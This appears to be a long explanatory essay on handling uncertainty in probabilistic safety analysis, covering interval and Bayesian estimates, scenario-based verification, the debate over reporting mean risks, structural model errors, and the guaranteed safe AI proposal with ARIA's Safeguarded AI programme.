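Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans six chains holding floating wind turbines in place. The robot may fail to clean a chain, in which case it can try again or move on. It may also cause catastrophic damage. Its plan must keep the probability of mission failure at or below 5% and leave enough energy to finish. Among the plans that meet both requirements, the robot selects one that cleans the most chains.

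Failed cleaning attempts are common enough to count. For these the researchers used an ordinary Bayesian estimate, which treats the prior as if it were earlier data. If the prior rate is λ₀ and the assessor trusts it as much as t₀ units of observation, then after n failures in t units the new estimate is

(t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t)

With a prior rate λ₀ of 0.0163 and a t₀ of 10, both close to the study's settings, one failure in 20 units of time would raise the estimate to about 0.039. To avoid relying on exact values of λ₀ and t₀, the method takes a range for each and calculates a range for the result.

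Catastrophic damage has never happened, so its rate needs the conservative method. At the low end of the study's inputs, the prior gives an 88% probability that the rate is at most 10<sup>−8</sup> and a 10% probability that it lies between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−7</sup>. The closed-form upper bound settles at about 1.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per unit of time, but only after around 100 million units of clean operation. After 1,000 units, the bound is about 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, more than 700 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the remaining 2% of probability, which the prior doesn't assign to a range.

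Before each cleaning attempt, the robot updated its ranges and checked the resulting interval model. At the third chain, all eight possible plans met the requirements at first, and the robot chose the one that would clean every remaining chain. The first attempt failed, leaving seven acceptable plans. The second also failed, leaving five, and the third succeeded. The robot became more cautious as the evidence got worse, which is how the method should behave.

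This is one simulated mission, and the researchers did not compare the robot with one that used point estimates, so the result does not show how much safety the ranges add. In separate tests with known rates, the estimates for regular events steadily approached the true values when the prior range contained them. A confident but wrong prior took many more observations to correct. The number of plans to check doubles with each additional chain.

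### A neural network that guides aircraft

In the vehicle example, q comes from track tests of the whole controller. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) started instead from data that developers of neural networks already collect. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading, and a controller steers based on these estimates.

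No existing method could analyse the camera, the weather and the network in full detail. The researchers replaced all three with a table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each estimate for each true position and heading. They filled in the table by counting the network's answers on 11,108 images. The counts for heading were:

| True heading | Network's answer: left | Straight | Right | Share correct |
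|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 96% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67% |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 52% |

With the table in place, the system is an ordinary Markov chain of modest size, however large the network is. The researchers calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees from it. They calculated confidence intervals for these probabilities directly from the counts, at levels from 95% to 99%.

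They then added a check that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether an answer is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. The check lowered the two calculated error probabilities and also narrowed the confidence intervals, although it left fewer images to count.

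The researchers calculated intervals only for the transitions they observed. No image of an aircraft heading left produced the answer "right", so that error has no interval. By the rule of three, however, zero occurrences in 2,101 images are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.14%. The analysis also assumes that the images are independent and typical of those the aircraft will encounter. If many of them came from the same few trips along a taxiway, they would contain less information than the same number of independent images.

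Computing time was another limit. The point calculation covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second, but the interval calculation could not get past four steps in two hours. Short horizons suit this system somewhat, because it steers only between nearby waypoints. At that early stage, Boeing cared more about trends than exact probabilities, and used the counts to decide how to retrain the network. That may be the best use of such an analysis when the data are this limited.

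### Shields built from recorded data

Both of these studies assess a system that already exists. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses ranges while an agent is still learning. The agent learns only from recordings of another policy and cannot try actions itself, a restriction that might be necessary if mistakes were dangerous.

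The method first turns the recordings into an interval MDP, using Hoeffding's inequality for each transition and the union bound to reach 90% confidence for the whole model. For every action in every state, it then calculates the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. A shield removes actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the agent learns using only the remaining actions. Galesloot and colleagues proved that, with at least 90% confidence, every action the shield allows meets the threshold in the real environment.

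Applying the theorem requires specifying which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The theorem also considers only the risk of each action from the current state onward, without counting risks the agent has already taken. An agent that accepts a small risk many times could therefore exceed the threshold over a whole run.

The researchers compared two learning methods with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, running each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions did better on average when data were scarce, but the difference shrank as the amount of recorded data grew. The shield helped more in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest task, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

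These results show that the shield is useful, but they are weaker evidence for the 90% guarantee. With four actions per state, the maze has at least 472,000 transitions, which share the permitted 10% chance of error. By Hoeffding's formula, estimating each transition's probability to within 0.01, which was also the maze's safety threshold, would take about 80,000 observations of every action in every state. When no action in a state meets the threshold, the program allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe, and the theorem no longer applies there. With ranges this wide, that probably happens often. The shield would still steer the agent away from the actions that look most dangerous, which may explain most of the improvement.

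## Probability distributions over the parameters, and what an average hides

The ranges in the previous section put the collision probability between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,800, but did not show which values in between were likely. The operator can instead put a probability distribution on p and q, then use the formula for x to turn it into a distribution of collision probabilities.

Suppose the operator treats all values of p and q as equally likely before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines this assumption with the counts from the road and the test track to give a distribution for each parameter, with a mean of 0.00105 for p and 0.0012 for q. A program can draw a value for each parameter from its distribution, calculate x, and repeat this many thousands of times. The results average about 1 in 7,900, and about one result in nine is above the limit of 1 in 5,000. The operator can say that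 the vehicle probably meets its limit, but only by accepting the starting assumption about p and q.

This procedure, known as Monte Carlo sampling, is routine in nuclear safety. A 2013 draft of the NRC's reactor guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, describes three levels of rigour for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). At the lowest level, the analyst uses point estimates and gives a range or a verbal discussion of the uncertainty. At the middle level, the analyst puts distributions on the inputs that contribute most to the risk, and at the highest level, on all inputs. The distributions come from Bayesian updating or expert judgement. Confidence intervals can't serve as these distributions because they don't give the probability of each value.

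Sampling also keeps shared parameters consistent. For the robot's gate, each draw uses one value of v for both passages, so the calculated chance of being trapped stays within its true range.

### Risky environments and risky trips

Consider a fleet about to enter a new city. With probability 0.9 the city is easy, and the risk of an accident is 0.000001 per trip. With probability 0.1 it is difficult, and the risk is 0.001. Two different probabilities describe this situation:

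- The probability that the city violates the limit of 0.0002 is 0.1.
- The probability of an accident on a single trip is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001009, or about 1 in 10,000.

The average risk is half the limit, but in one city in ten the risk is five times the limit. A report that gives only the average would not show this.

Let θ be the parameter values, x(θ) the accident probability they produce, and λ the limit. The share of environments that violate the limit is P(x(θ) > λ), which Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) call the violation risk in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. The overall chance of an accident is the mean, E[x(θ)]. If the violation risk is v, the mean can be as high as v + (1 − v)λ, because accidents could be certain in every violating environment and have probability λ in all the others.

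### The scenario approach

A large model has no convenient formula for x(θ), but an analyst can still sample environments to estimate the share that violate the limit. The analyst draws, say, 1,000 sets of parameter values, runs an ordinary model checker on each, and counts how many exceed the limit. If all 1,000 pass, the calculation is the same as for hazard tests without failures, with environments in place of trials, and the analyst can state with 99% confidence that at most 1 − 0.01<sup>1/1000</sup>, or about 0.46%, of environments violate the limit. If 10 fail, the bound rises to about 2%.

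The number of samples needed does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has, but region verification often becomes impractical beyond a few parameters. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) analysed a simulated delivery drone with 900 random parameters and about 10,000 states. A full run with 5,000 samples took nine and a half minutes.

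Their method comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. It gives two guarantees. The first applies when the analyst sets the limit after seeing the results, at the highest of the 1,000 calculated risks. With 99% confidence, at most 0.46% of environments have a higher risk than that. The second applies to a limit fixed in advance, and their formula gives a weaker bound of about 1.1% when every sample passes. The analyst can get 0.46% in this case too by using the Clopper-Pearson calculation, which applies because each sample either passes or fails a fixed limit. Their formula for fixed limits replaces an incorrect one in the conference version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), so a safety case should rely on the later paper.

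The drone had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90%, and the parameters described the weather. Badings and colleagues assumed that the operator observes the weather each day and can choose a policy to suit it. Their result is therefore the share of days on which at least one policy meets the 90% requirement. It doesn't show whether one fixed policy would meet the requirement on all those days.

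Schnitzer and colleagues deal with the harder case of a single policy that must work in environments nobody has seen yet. They also drop the assumption that the analyst knows the transition probabilities in each sampled environment. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test runs from a number of environments, such as drone flights on different days, and divide the environments into a training set and a verification set.
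2. Use the training set to find a robust policy.
3. For each environment in the verification set, build an interval MDP from the test runs and calculate a worst-case bound on the policy's performance.
4. Combine these bounds into one statement about how often the policy will fall short in a new environment.

The last step needed a new theorem because the standard scenario approach assumes that the analyst knows the exact result for every sample, whereas here each result is only a bound that holds with some confidence. The analyst can also discard the few worst environments as outliers, which strengthens the performance guarantee but raises the violation risk.

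The scenario approach bounds the share of environments that violate the limit, but not how badly they violate it. If 1,000 sampled environments all meet an accident probability limit of 0.0002, up to 0.46% of environments could still have an accident probability of 1. The average risk could then be about 0.0048, or 24 times the limit. The approach can also require many samples. Reducing the possible share of violating environments to 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000 samples that all meet the limit, which may be feasible on a computer but not if each sample takes a day of test flights.

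The guarantee is also limited to the distribution from which the samples came. Badings and colleagues repeated the drone analysis under three assumptions about the wind. When all the weather conditions were equally likely, they could guarantee with 99.99% confidence that the drone met its requirement on at least 90.6% of days. That figure fell to 77.0% when conditions that pushed the drone north were twice as likely as the others, and to 76.8% when conditions that pushed it west were twice as likely.

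Bounding how wrong the distribution could be partly solves this problem. If no kind of environment is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the sampling distribution, the share of violating environments is at most ten times as large, so the 0.46% becomes at most 4.6%. This correction doesn't work for environments that the sampling distribution leaves out entirely.

### Fitting a polynomial to the samples

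Counting passes and failures discards most of what the model checker has calculated. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, instead fit a polynomial to the calculated probabilities, which gives a cheap estimate for every parameter value. Their program chooses the coefficients that make the largest error on any sample as small as possible. This largest error is the margin. If the program uses at least

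**(2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m)**

samples, where m is the number of quantities it has to choose, then with confidence 1 − η the polynomial is within the margin for all but a share ε of parameter values.

One of their examples is a cloud service that admits a request with probability p and repairs a fault locally with probability q. The chance that a request eventually succeeds is a complicated function of p and q, partly because the best policy changes from one region to another. With ε and η both at 0.05, the program has to choose three coefficients and the margin, so it needs 280 samples. The result is

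−0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q

with a margin of 0.082. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the polynomial gives 0.456 and the true value is 0.397, so the error is within the margin. But at p = q = 0.2, a corner of the allowed region, the polynomial gives −0.07, which is not even a possible probability. The true value there is 0.04, so the error of 0.11 exceeds the margin. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which allows larger errors for up to 5% of parameter values.

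Failures of the approximation in those places matter for a safety analysis because the highest risk often occurs at a corner, as it does for the vehicle. Chi and colleagues also give a method of searching for the polynomial's highest or lowest value, but their bound on the search error requires extra assumptions, including that the relevant points are not among the exceptions. A margin of 0.082 would also be useless for a collision probability near 0.0001. A quadratic would be much more accurate for the vehicle, since x is almost proportional to pq, but the analyst would have to check that the margin was far smaller than the limit.

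### Certificates for several requirements

Real systems usually have several requirements, and one set of parameter values may violate more than one of them. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, calculate how many random parameter values a tester should try in order to find the violations. If a<sub>j</sub> is the probability that one random test reveals a violation of requirement j, the expected number of requirements with no violation found after k tests is

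**Σ<sub>j</sub> (1 − a<sub>j</sub>)<sup>k</sup>**

The tester stops when this sum is small enough. To save time, the program first fits a polynomial for each requirement and adds its margin to mark out a region where violations are possible. It runs the exact model checker only on test values inside that region.

On ten standard models with 28 requirements in total, 9 to 13 tests brought the expected number of undiscovered requirements below 0.1. So few tests were enough because a single random test revealed a violation of any given requirement about 34% to 45% of the time. A violation that occurs for only 0.1% of parameter values would take about 2,300 tests to find with 90% probability.

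Two choices in these experiments limit what the certificates establish. The researchers state that they drew parameter values from a uniform distribution, not from one measured in deployment. They also used a regularised fit, which penalises large coefficients but lacks the theoretical guarantee, because the fit that has the guarantee could overfit the samples.

Their own comparison of the two methods, on 20 requirements, was less one-sided. The certified fit had a larger average error on every requirement but marked out a tighter region. On average, true violations covered about 41% of the parameter space, the certified regions 47% and the regularised regions 54%. Neither method missed a violation in 200 test values.

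To replace the lost guarantee, Chi and colleagues drew 256 fresh parameter values and checked each one exactly. For 27 of the 28 requirements, no violation fell outside the marked region, which bounds the share of parameter values with a missed violation at 3.1%. The other requirement had one miss and a bound of 4.1%. All these bounds hold simultaneously with at least 97.5% confidence. Fresh samples are a sound way to check any approximation, but they do not correct for differences between a uniform distribution and the real one.

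### The case for using only the mean

There is a serious argument that an analyst with a distribution of risks should use only its mean. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) describes the unknown probability as a "definitive number" that a person would assign to the event if they knew it. Until then, they must assign the mean of its distribution to be consistent. For the fleet's next trip, the mean is 0.0001009. The median, 0.000001, would be about 100 times too low.

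The same holds for decisions. If a trip brings a benefit B and an accident causes a loss L, the expected value of the trip is B − Lx when the risk is x. Averaging over the possible values of x gives B − L × E[x], so any two distributions with the same mean lead to the same choice. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) therefore concludes that describing uncertainty about probabilities, as official guidance urges analysts to do, is worthless to someone who must make a final decision on the information available now.

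The argument is correct for a single trip, but it depends on linearity. Mosleh and Bier (1996) point out in *Uncertainty about probability* that uncertainty about a probability can matter whenever the quantity of interest is not a linear function of it.

### Many trips in the same city

The chance of at least one accident in 10,000 trips is 1 − (1 − x)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is not linear in x. Using the mean risk for x gives 64%. The correct calculation works out the chance for each kind of city and then averages. An easy city has a 1% chance of at least one accident, and a difficult one has a chance of almost 100%, so the overall probability is

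0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. The expected number of accidents is 1.009 in both calculations. The true risk, though, is a 10% chance of about ten accidents and a 90% chance of almost certainly none.

The 64% would be right if every trip took place in a different, independently chosen city. What matters is how many trips share the same unknown risk:

| Cities | Trips in each | Chance of at least one accident |
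|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 100 | 100 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 64% |

An operator who cares only about the total number of accidents can use the mean in every row. One who would lose their licence after a single accident should prefer the first row, while one who could survive one accident but not ten should prefer the last.

### Safeguards that share an unknown failure rate

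Using the mean probability overstates the chance of at least one accident over repeated trips but understates the chance that redundant safeguards all fail. Suppose a vehicle has two obstacle detectors of the same design. Each fails with the same unknown probability q, which is 0.000001 with probability 0.9 and 0.001 with probability 0.1. Given q, the detectors fail independently, so both fail with probability q².

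Squaring the mean gives about 1 in 98 million. The correct figure is the mean of the square:

0.9 × 0.000001² + 0.1 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million, which is about ten times as high. The difference between the two is exactly the variance of q. With three detectors, the same mistake would understate the risk almost a hundredfold.

The NRC draft calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. The analyst estimates the failure rates of identical components from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one, it is too low for all. Wilson and Hunt (2000) object that treating components as correlated because they share a data distribution is overly conservative, and that assuming no correlation is more realistic. Whether they are right depends on what the distribution describes. The figure of 1 in 98 million is correct if each detector has its own failure rate, drawn separately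 from a varied population, but it is ten times too low if the detectors are two copies of the same software with one unknown rate. Copies of one AI model seem closer to the second case, and even the higher figure may be too optimistic for them because they could fail on the same inputs.

Defenders of the mean can accept both calculations. "At least one accident in 10,000 trips" is also a single event, and its probability of 11% is also a mean. The error was to average the input before calculating the outcome. But someone who receives only the figure 0.0001009 cannot calculate the 11% or the joint failure probability from it. Howard shows that the number of accidents in n trips depends on the first n moments of the distribution, which are the averages of x, x², and so on up to x<sup>n</sup>.

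### The value of finding out

A distribution also determines how much an operator can learn. If the fleet has an accident on its first trip, the probability that the city is difficult rises from 10% to 99%, and the risk on the next trip rises about tenfold. Howard gives a nuclear example in which the failure of one plant significantly raises the probability of failure at a second. After 1,000 trips without an accident, by contrast, the probability that the city is difficult falls from 10% to about 4%.

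Suppose each trip earns $1 and each accident is a minor collision that costs $5,000. At the mean risk, accidents cost about 50 cents per trip, so the fleet should operate, and its expected profit over 10,000 trips is about $5,000. In a difficult city, however, accidents cost $5 per trip, so the fleet should not operate. An operator who could learn the type of city in advance would expect to make about $9,000, so that information is worth up to $4,000.

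Even without advance tests, the operator could raise the expected profit to about $8,500 by withdrawing after the first accident. An operator who took 0.0001009 as the exact risk would see no reason for this rule, because an accident would not change their estimate of the risk on the next trip.

These gains exist only if the operator can still change the decision. If even one occurrence of a harm is unacceptable, withdrawing afterwards does not help, so the operator has to learn from tests or near misses beforehand. If neither is possible and the decision is final, the argument for the mean applies again.

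### Disagreement over the distribution

All of this assumes one agreed distribution. The earlier result for the vehicle, an average risk of 1 in 7,900, came from treating all values of p and q as equally likely before the tests. Another analyst might treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a rate between 0.0001 and 0.001 is as plausible as one between 0.001 and 0.01. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, but with the same data, the second lowers the average risk to 1 in 10,000 and the chance that the vehicle violates its limit from about 11% to 5%.

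Disagreement can be much larger where data are scarce. Suppose one expert gives the new city a 1% chance of being difficult and another gives it 30%. The first expert's mean risk is 0.000011, below the 0.0002 limit, and the second's is 0.0003, above it. The average of the two is 0.000156, which meets the limit but hides the second expert's view that the fleet is unsafe. Testing could settle the disagreement, because after 5,000 trips without an accident, both experts would put the risk below 0.000005.

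Without such tests, it is doubtful that there is a single mean to report. Mosleh and Bier separate two sources of uncertainty about a probability. Uncertainty about underlying facts, such as the type of city, fits comfortably within the standard theory, but uncertainty that comes from a person's inability to form a precise judgement does not appear to fit its axioms. Other theories represent this imprecision directly. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) represents a person's beliefs by a class of probability distributions and a measure of how reliable each one is. Nau, in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, uses lower and upper probabilities with confidence weights, partly to combine the judgements of several experts. For the fleet, the simplest version of this approach is to report both means, 0.000011 and 0.0003, and the assumption about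 the city that accounts for the difference.

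## Errors in the structure of the model

The vehicle's operator used road data and track tests to calculate a collision probability between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,800. If the vehicle moves to a busy city centre where p is 0.005, its collision probability there is about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is outside the range. The operator's counts and formulas were correct, and the range contained the true risk at the first site, but it did not apply to the city.

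More data from the first site would mislead the operator further. With a hundred times as many observations and the same rates, the range would shrink to between about 1 in 11,400 and 1 in 8,800, which would look more trustworthy but be further from the city's risk.

Because the model keeps p separate from q, the operator can reuse the old range for q after the move and re-estimate only p, by driving 20,000 steps in the city and counting hazards. About 100 would turn up, which gives a 95% range for p of 0.0041 to 0.0061. Combined with the old range for q, this puts the collision probability between about 1 in 7,600 and 1 in 700. The calculation still assumes that the controller fails as often on the city's hazards as on the staged ones. For advanced AI systems in general, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, doubt that watching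 a system's outputs in the lab can give certainty about its behaviour elsewhere.

### Faults that no parameter range covers

A new city changes the value of a parameter that the model already contains. Other errors concern things the model leaves out. Suppose other drivers sometimes run into the back of the vehicle during normal driving, with probability 0.000005 per step. The four-state chain has no transition from normal driving straight to a collision. Adding one gives

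x = (0.000001 + 0.000005)/(0.000006 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700, six times the original figure. In 20,000 steps of recorded driving, the operator would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such crash, and so might never think of adding it.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a real case of this kind, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The predicted range covered only the reactions that the designers had included in the model.

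Analysts of reactors and aircraft can usually list the ways a system might fail before they calculate anything. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that analysts can't do this for the most advanced AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended environments. If so, states missing from the model are likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for the industries that developed these methods.

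A model can also have the right events and still be wrong about how they depend on the past. Suppose that hazards really come in clusters: a cluster starts with probability 0.0005 per step, and after each hazard there is an even chance that another follows at once. The average cluster then has two hazards, so the operator still counts about one hazard per 1,000 steps. Suppose also that the controller fails on 1 in 1,000 isolated hazards but on 1 in 100 that arrive while it is recovering from the last one. Over a trip of 100 steps, the risk is about

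100 × 0.0005 × (0.001 + 0.01) = 0.00055

The track tests stage one hazard at a time, so q = 0.001 is correct for those conditions. Both measured inputs are accurate, but the calculated risk is more than five times too low. An analyst who knew about the clusters could correct the chain by adding a state for a vehicle that has not yet recovered.

Drift is harder to notice because the counts can look normal. If the hazard rate rose steadily from 0 to 0.002 while the operator was recording, the operator would still see about 20 hazards in 20,000 steps. The 95% range of 0.0006 to 0.0015 would then cover the average rate during recording but not the current rate.

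People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, which could invalidate a safety record from a million miles of driving. In such cases p depends partly on the controller's policy. Suppose an update makes the controller more cautious and halves q to 0.0005, but pedestrians learn that the vehicle always gives way and step out three times as often. The product pq rises from 0.000001 to 0.0000015, so the more cautious controller has 50% more collisions. Measurements of p made before the update could not have revealed this increase.

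### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Nobody can list every possible fault of this kind, but an analyst can at least allow for their existence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg start from the observation that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters to a decision-maker is then

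**P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)**

Suppose a report puts the risk at 0.000001, the chance that its argument is unsound is 1 in 1,000, and the risk in that case is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

which is 11 times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had claimed a risk of one in a billion, the total would still be about 0.00001, so further work to reduce the claimed number would achieve almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records an extreme case, in which a physicist spoke of collider risks below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough for such a number to be the actual risk.

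The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. The vehicle's claimed risk is 1 in 10,000, and the same two doubts raise the total by only 10%.

When a claimed risk is extremely small, doubt about the argument behind it almost always raises the overall estimate, because nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, such doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They also apply their argument to itself. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion, and their method revises this to one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

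The formula requires two inputs that no report supplies. The record of published science is one source of evidence for the first, the chance of unsoundness. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The rate of serious flaws is probably at least that high, since many never lead to a retraction, but it may differ in other fields.

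Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, and estimate the reliability of each. Some error rates for calculations are known. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors. Software for parametric models also makes errors, including the wrong answers that Quatmann and colleagues found in PRISM's fastest configuration. Small error rates build up over a long argument. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory needed about 30 steps to bound the probability of one kind of disaster at two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The analysis did contain a flaw, which two other researchers found and corrected after the collider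 had been running for five years.

The risk if the argument is unsound is the harder input to estimate. An analyst can reasonably start with what they would have believed without the argument, based for example on the accident rate of comparable systems. Such a rate exists for automated vehicles but may not for a new kind of physics experiment or AI system. Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what value to use.

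The two inputs also have to refer to the same set of flaws. If an analyst counts every rounding error as unsoundness, the first input may be 10%, but the second should be small because most of those errors would leave the conclusion intact. Combining a high rate of trivial errors with the risk that follows an error that invalidates the conclusion would exaggerate the danger.

Even careful estimates leave a wide range. Suppose the claimed risk is 0.000001. If the chance of unsoundness is between 0.1% and 1%, and the risk in that case is between 0.1% and 10%, the total risk is between about 0.000002 and 0.001. The formula is therefore poor at producing a new number, but much better at showing when a claimed probability is too small to take at face value.

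### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe AI" is an important test of how far a model can carry a safety claim, because under it every guarantee is relative to a model of the world. The authors, who include several prominent AI researchers, doubt that testing alone can ever provide enough assurance for powerful systems. They propose three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
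- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The vehicle example has the same parts on a small scale. The four-state chain is the world model, the limit of one collision in 5,000 trips is the specification, and the software that checks a region of parameter values is the verifier.

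Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
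| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are faithful abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors, for example, and a looser one of its users.

The proposal requires the world model to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities over different models, while Knightian uncertainty applies where nobody has good grounds to choose probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian, so the model lists a set of things each person might do and the proof has to hold for all of them. Robust MDPs treat uncertain transition probabilities the same way.

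They also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

**(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>**

This is a cautious version of the formula from Ord and colleagues because it assumes that any error in the model leads to disaster. To keep this extra doubt below 1 in 5,000 over the vehicle's 100-step trips, ε must be below about 0.000002. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take around 1.5 million steps with no discrepancy between the model and the world.

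#### The critics and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a more detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified properties of its onboard software, but nobody had a proof about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. He also considers the proposal's idea of checking whether a DNA sequence is harmful. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell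 for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may act on it for years.

A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the proposal also includes much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving this requires a model of the machine and a list of the pathogens, with no simulation of human bodies. The reply is fair, but Dalrymple and colleagues also list a system that would bound the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's objection still applies to that goal.

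Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers the general objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model does not have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen. For example, a model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

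For the vehicle, a model that allows any p up to 0.01 would be a sound overapproximation for both the suburb and the city. But with the existing range for q, its upper bound on the collision probability is about 1 in 430, so it could not show that the vehicle meets its limit in either place. The problem is harder with people, because if the set of possible behaviour includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of the vehicle at the last moment, no controller can pass. The main disagreement is whether any set can be wide enough to contain the truth and still narrow enough to prove anything useful. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology, which a persuasive AI system might exploit.

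Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because humans may be unable to inspect a model inside a powerful AI system. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit enough for outsiders to challenge.

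#### The British programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme has £59 million in backing, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only after verification, and to win agreement that such systems should be deployed only in this way.

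The plan has since changed a great deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme stopped its machine-learning phase because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that the abilities it wanted would probably arrive anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into software tools for modelling and proof. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its current director, Ammann, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will run until the end of 2027, and its first area of application will be cybersecurity.

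ARIA is now inviting teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and having a separate team attack each finished system. There is good evidence that this can work. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

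These changes move the work towards software, where the world model can be small and exact, and away from the open-ended settings that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had in mind, though ARIA did not present them as a concession to the critics. Ammann expects that as AI systems get better at finding proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans still have to check. Better provers would therefore make errors in the world model a larger share of the remaining risk.

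### Several models, and averages of them

A more modest response to structural doubt is to build several models and compare them. The vehicle's operator now has three:

| Model | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| Original four states | 0.0001 |
| With clustered hazards | 0.00055 |
| With crashes from behind | 0.0006 |

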